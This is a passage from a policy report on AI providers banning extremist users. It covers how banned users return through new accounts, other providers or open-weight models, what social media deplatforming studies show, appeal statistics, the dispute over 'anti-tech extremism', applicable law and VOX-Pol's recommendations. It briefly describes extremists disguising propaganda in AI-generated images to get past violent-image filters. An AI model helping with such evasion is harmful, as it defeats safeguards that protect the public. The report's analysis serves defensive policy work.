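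A ban also leaves the assistant unchanged for the next user. In GNET's analysis of the 2025 and 2026 cases, this matters most if chatbots themselves help to push people towards violence, because removing one extremist would not remove the cause. The remedy would be to change how the assistant responds. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a study in which Claude was the only model that consistently calmed such conversations and encouraged users to talk to people they trusted. Closing an account ends the chance to try this with that user, but nobody knows whether it works better than a ban, because the study judged the replies and did not follow any users.

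### Where a banned user can go

The simplest response to a ban is to open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. Providers can make this harder by checking identities. Anthropic began introducing identity checks in 2026 for certain capabilities and during routine reviews, partly to prevent abuse and enforce its policies, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). These checks would stop some people from returning under a false name, but they don't stop anyone from using a borrowed account. They are also a greater burden on people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and journalists' sources.

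A banned user can move to another provider in a few minutes, and the new company will usually know nothing about the ban. But the user has to explain everything again, which gives the new company its own chance to notice what they are doing. Whether it does depends on its safeguards, which varied widely in the tests described earlier.

An open-weight model can be run without a provider. One example is the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, whose developers take responsible release seriously. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that people must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading the model, and that the download system records their agreement. The record might help an investigator later, but the developers cannot see what anyone asks the model or recall a copy. They therefore have to do their safety work before release, and their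 manual checks covered topics such as explosives, insurgency and information operations.

Running a model at home takes some skill, and the larger models need expensive hardware. These obstacles would put off a teenager acting on impulse more than an organised group like Boko Haram. A ban probably works best against users with the least patience and the fewest resources. This group matters because many of the known plotters were young people acting alone.

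### Evidence from social media bans

No published study follows extremists after a provider closes their AI accounts. The nearest evidence comes from social media, where companies have removed extremists for more than a decade. The chapter *Drawing Lessons from Efforts at Moderating Extremism* makes the general case for using this history as a guide to AI, on the grounds that "the technology is new, but the threat is old".

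J. M. Berger and Heather Perez showed in *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (2016) that Islamic State users who repeatedly opened new accounts after being suspended still lost most of their followers. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017) that after Reddit closed two hateful forums, many of their users left the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent.

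Removing leaders can also affect their followers. *Disrupting Hate* (2023), by Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi, researchers at Facebook's parent company, examined the removal of six hate organisations from Facebook. Afterwards, the organisations' core audiences saw and produced less hateful content on the site. The finding covers only Facebook, and some of those people may have looked for the same material elsewhere.

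In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tracked two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted them. Both became smaller and less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but in one, the people who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before. Restricting a community may still be worthwhile as a way to limit propaganda, since a smaller audience means fewer recruits. The findings are less reassuring about violence, because one angrier member can do a great deal of harm.

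The strongest evidence from social media bans concerns the loss of followers, so it does not apply to AI assistants. Extremists banned from Twitter lost followers who had taken months to gather, but the user of an assistant has none, and a new account works as well as the old one within minutes. Other people can see a social media ban, while normally only the user and the company know about a ban from an assistant. Researchers could also track the Reddit users on their new websites, but nobody can observe a person who has moved to a model on a home computer.

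The social media findings apply better to propaganda teams, because a group that loses several accounts in a week has to replace them, teach its members the new arrangements and accept interruptions to its output. The findings apply least to someone who wants a single document or a few answers.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, up from 1,700 in the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). The table also includes figures from Anthropic's February and August 2025 reports, and its percentages are based on the company's rounded numbers.

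| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Users appealed against about 3.5 per cent of the bans in 2026, about the same share as before, but their appeals succeeded about three times as often. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. Anthropic does not break the figures down by reason, so the error rate for bans over extremism cannot be calculated from them.

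The 42,000 reversals amount to about 0.4 per cent of all bans in the period. This probably underestimates the rate of mistaken bans, because some people who lose an account unfairly do not appeal. The 10.6 per cent success rate of appeals probably overestimates it, because people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than spammers do. Anthropic could narrow this range by re-examining a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

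User reports give some idea of what an appeal involves, though nobody has verified them. In the forum post *None-US Claude users*, a suspended customer complained that Anthropic had not identified the date, conversation or topic behind the decision, and that a review would take about ten business days. The customer tried to download past conversations and got almost nothing. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, by a farming technology worker, describes about 70 colleagues waking up to suspension emails. Each email invited its recipient to appeal individually, so the worker at first thought the ban concerned only one account.

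An appeal that takes ten business days would be useless to a journalist who needs to translate a claim of responsibility on the night of an attack. A classifier may flag a researcher as a propagandist for pasting in dozens of communiqués to compare them, and a novelist whose account is closed over a fictional attacker's manifesto may also lose a year of notes. No provider publishes ban figures for these groups. Such figures would miss some of the harm anyway, because people who fear losing an account may avoid the subject.

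An undisclosed restriction can be harder to contest than a ban. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had agreed to disclose when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. Without such a notice, a user may mistake a weaker answer for the assistant's best work. A researcher measuring how well assistants handle extremist texts could publish wrong results without realizing it.

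Providers can also fail to act when somebody warns them. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by CCDH, the campaign group behind *Killer apps*, describes how researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin used OpenAI's EU reporting form to flag harmful answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI responded to only one of the 20 reports. They concerned subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, so the result does not show how OpenAI treats a report of a planned attack. It does suggest that a bystander who used the form might not have received an answer.

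### The dispute over "anti-tech extremism"

A search for extremists can go wrong before any classifier runs if the people in charge define extremism too broadly. In 2026 American journalists published police and intelligence documents on "anti-tech violent extremism", a label that could cover peaceful opponents of AI data centres.

Wired's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* drew on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. One fusion center in northern Virginia listed observing and photographing a data center as an example of suspicious activity, according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of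 anti-tech extremists* noted that the documents seemed to put different ideologies, ordinary concerns and social media trolling into one category.

Someone planning sabotage might well photograph a data centre, but so might a local reporter, a resident preparing a planning objection or someone interested in architecture. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told Wired that suspicious activity reports are "incredibly unreliable" and let officers see what they want to see. Reynolds feared that agencies would apply the label to people who lawfully oppose the AI industry.

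Philadelphia's police intelligence center made a similar assessment in a December 2025 bulletin. Its analysts judged that extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres, citing online posts about burning them down, but said they lacked specific information about plans against any site near the city. They listed vandalism, protests and "more disruptive First Amendment activity" as forms that local opposition might take, grouping constitutionally protected protest with a crime.

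The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* includes the police reply. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a spokesperson, would not discuss the bulletin but said officers routinely analyse public information to identify threats to infrastructure, events and communities. He said such assessments were meant to provide awareness, "not to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, called the bulletin an effort to demonise community opposition.

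The authorities can cite recent violence. In April 2026 somebody fired 13 bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers". That month, prosecutors charged a Texas man over a firebomb attack on an AI executive's home. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* treats both incidents as warnings, but says that they do not establish a movement and that most opposition to data centres is lawful. It recommends looking for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action rather than hostility to AI.

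A provider would also do better to use those signs than the label. An opponent of a data centre may ask an assistant which substation will supply it, how much water it will use and who approved the permit, and a saboteur might ask the same questions. A classifier trained on documents that treat opposition as a warning sign would flag many campaigners. Providers have particular reason to be careful because these campaigners are objecting to the industry's own buildings. No public report shows that a provider has closed an account over lawful opposition to a data centre.

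Wrongly treating campaigners as extremists could also make violence more likely. It may convince some people that peaceful protest is pointless, according to a CTC Sentinel analysis cited by the Counter Extremism Project. The analysis is theoretical, but the effect is plausible, and an unexplained ban from an AI assistant could strengthen that belief.

### What the law requires

Most of the laws on terrorist content predate AI assistants, and several of them turn on whether the material is public or private.

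| Rule | Does it clearly reach a private chat with an assistant? |
|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation: removal within one hour of an order | No, it covers material offered to the public |
| EU Digital Services Act: reasons for a suspension, and reports of threats to life | Probably, if the assistant counts as a hosting service |
| EU Digital Services Act: appeal to an outside body | No, this applies to platforms that publish users' content |
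| UK Online Safety Act 2023: action against terrorist content | Only if the assistant searches the web or lets users share content |
| UK Terrorism Act 2000: duty to report information that could prevent terrorism | Yes for people in Britain, doubtful for staff abroad |
| US ban on knowingly providing services to designated terrorist groups | Yes |
| US Stored Communications Act: limits on disclosing messages | Disputed |
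| US Section 230: protection from liability for users' content | Doubtful for text the assistant writes |

In the EU, a provider's duties depend largely on whether its assistant is a hosting service, meaning one that stores information at a user's request. Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, argues that chatbots fit this definition because they store prompts. A hosting service must tell users why it has suspended them over what they wrote. It must also promptly tell the authorities when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, a duty similar to the reporting law that Canadian politicians have asked for. Kaun works for CCDH, which campaigns for stricter rules, but this is a natural reading of the definition.

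OpenAI's report for 2024 under the Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT accounts that it closed for content violations, while Anthropic treats only some features of Claude.ai as covered by the Act. A German user banned by both companies might therefore have clearer rights against OpenAI, until a court or regulator settles what the Act covers.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing serious risks to society, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Whether it also covers ordinary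 chat, which does not necessarily search the web, remains unsettled. They see an argument that OpenAI must assess chat's risks anyway because chat is a "related system".

The designation will let approved researchers request data for studies of serious risks. They could in principle ask how many accounts OpenAI closed over extremism and how often it reversed the decision. The designation does not give banned users an outside appeal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a certified body that hears disputes over suspended accounts on six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, but no chatbot. EU data protection law may offer another route because it restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, though it is debatable whether losing an assistant is serious enough.

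The EU's AI Act deals mainly with models and does not give users a right to contest a ban. Its code of practice for general-purpose models names four serious risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Heath (2026) points out in *Closing the Gap* that terrorism is not a category of its own.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act as Parliament passed it covers search services and services where users share content. Many assistants now search the web, which brings at least that function within the Act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The older duty in the Terrorism Act is broader, because it applies to anyone who knows or believes they have information that could help prevent an act of terrorism. A reviewer in London who recognised a plan for such an act could commit an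 offence by staying silent without a reasonable excuse.

The United States has no general law requiring companies to remove terrorist content, and no general federal law requiring them to explain a suspension. A provider may close an account for almost any reason its contract allows. It has a strong legal reason to do so if it discovers that the user belongs to a designated group such as Boko Haram, because knowingly providing a service to that group can be a crime. The knowledge requirement means the law applies only after someone at the company has worked out who the user is.

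American authorities can compel a company to hand over records, though they normally need a warrant for the content of messages. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. These cover all kinds of investigation, and 146 is very few compared with the number of conversations OpenAI holds. The Stored Communications Act limits voluntary disclosure but allows it in an emergency involving death or serious injury. If other courts share Judge Corley's doubts about whether the Act applies to ChatGPT, companies could volunteer information more freely and users would have less protection.

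In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies were not liable for aiding an Islamic State attack merely because they let the group's supporters use services open to everyone. The case is a weaker precedent for AI providers because an assistant writes an individual answer to each question, and the Tumbler Ridge suits may test the comparison. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person may be able to sue without proving that the provider was careless. The person would still have to show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

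The pending proposals would mostly add information and duties of care, and would not settle when to ban someone. In the US, the proposed Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would give Congress a yearly assessment for six years, but Heath notes that it would place no duty on the companies. CCDH (2026) wants the EU to make "online chatbots" a separate category when it reviews the Digital Services Act in 2027. Kaun's version would extend rules on risk assessment, protection of minors and transparency to chatbots, even though their conversations are private. Also including a right to an outside appeal would fill the largest gap for people whom a provider bans by mistake.

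### What VOX-Pol recommends

In October 2026, Allysa Czerwinsky and Stuart Macdonald, writing for the research network VOX-Pol, set out recommendations for AI developers based on a report produced with the Christchurch Call Foundation. The report also makes recommendations to governments and to services that host content (VOX-Pol, 2026). Czerwinsky and Macdonald mainly argue that general tests of what a model can do miss how particular movements use it. They want developers to work with specialists to test models against each movement's habits, and to publish the tests in transparency reports and in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

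VOX-Pol researchers found jihadists using AI interior design tools to create images of luxurious rooms with a propaganda video showing on a television. Others hid the faces of well-known leaders in landscapes. A general filter for violent images would probably allow both kinds of image.

The case for involving specialists is weaker when users ask for practical guidance. The attackers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs had very different beliefs, yet both asked about explosives. An assistant can recognise such a request without information about the user's ideology. Specialists could still help it recognise a disguised request or interpret a reference to an earlier attacker.

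More specific tests could also produce more false positives if providers built a separate classifier for each. VOX-Pol studied four kinds of movement. If a classifier for each kind wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the billion users in the invented example, the four together could flag up to 4 million harmless people, compared with 1 million for a single classifier with the same error rate. Specialised classifiers would have to be considerably more accurate than a general one to be worth using. Developers should therefore publish how often each one flags historians, journalists and campaigners, as well as how many extremists it catches.

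The call for openness about testing is easy to support. Heath found that OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned extremism in recent system cards without defining it, and that Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash had no similar language. Heath advises OpenAI and Anthropic as a tester and runs a company in this field, so he would benefit commercially from more testing, but readers can check the system cards.

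Czerwinsky and Macdonald also want AI companies and social media platforms to share warning signs routinely, and to let outside researchers and people who work in violence prevention contribute. VOX-Pol points to two existing bodies that could help. In early 2026, GIFCT set up a group for sharing such warning signs. The Frontier Model Forum brings together the leading AI developers but does not focus on terrorism.

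Sharing information between companies would make it harder for a banned user to start again with another provider. It could also help when the signs are spread across services, such as when a suspect consults an assistant and posts threats on Telegram. To avoid spreading mistaken bans, companies could exchange patterns of misuse and known extremist texts freely, but share names only after a person had reviewed the case. Appeals currently reach only the company that imposed the ban, so anyone whose name was shared would also need a way to have it removed everywhere.
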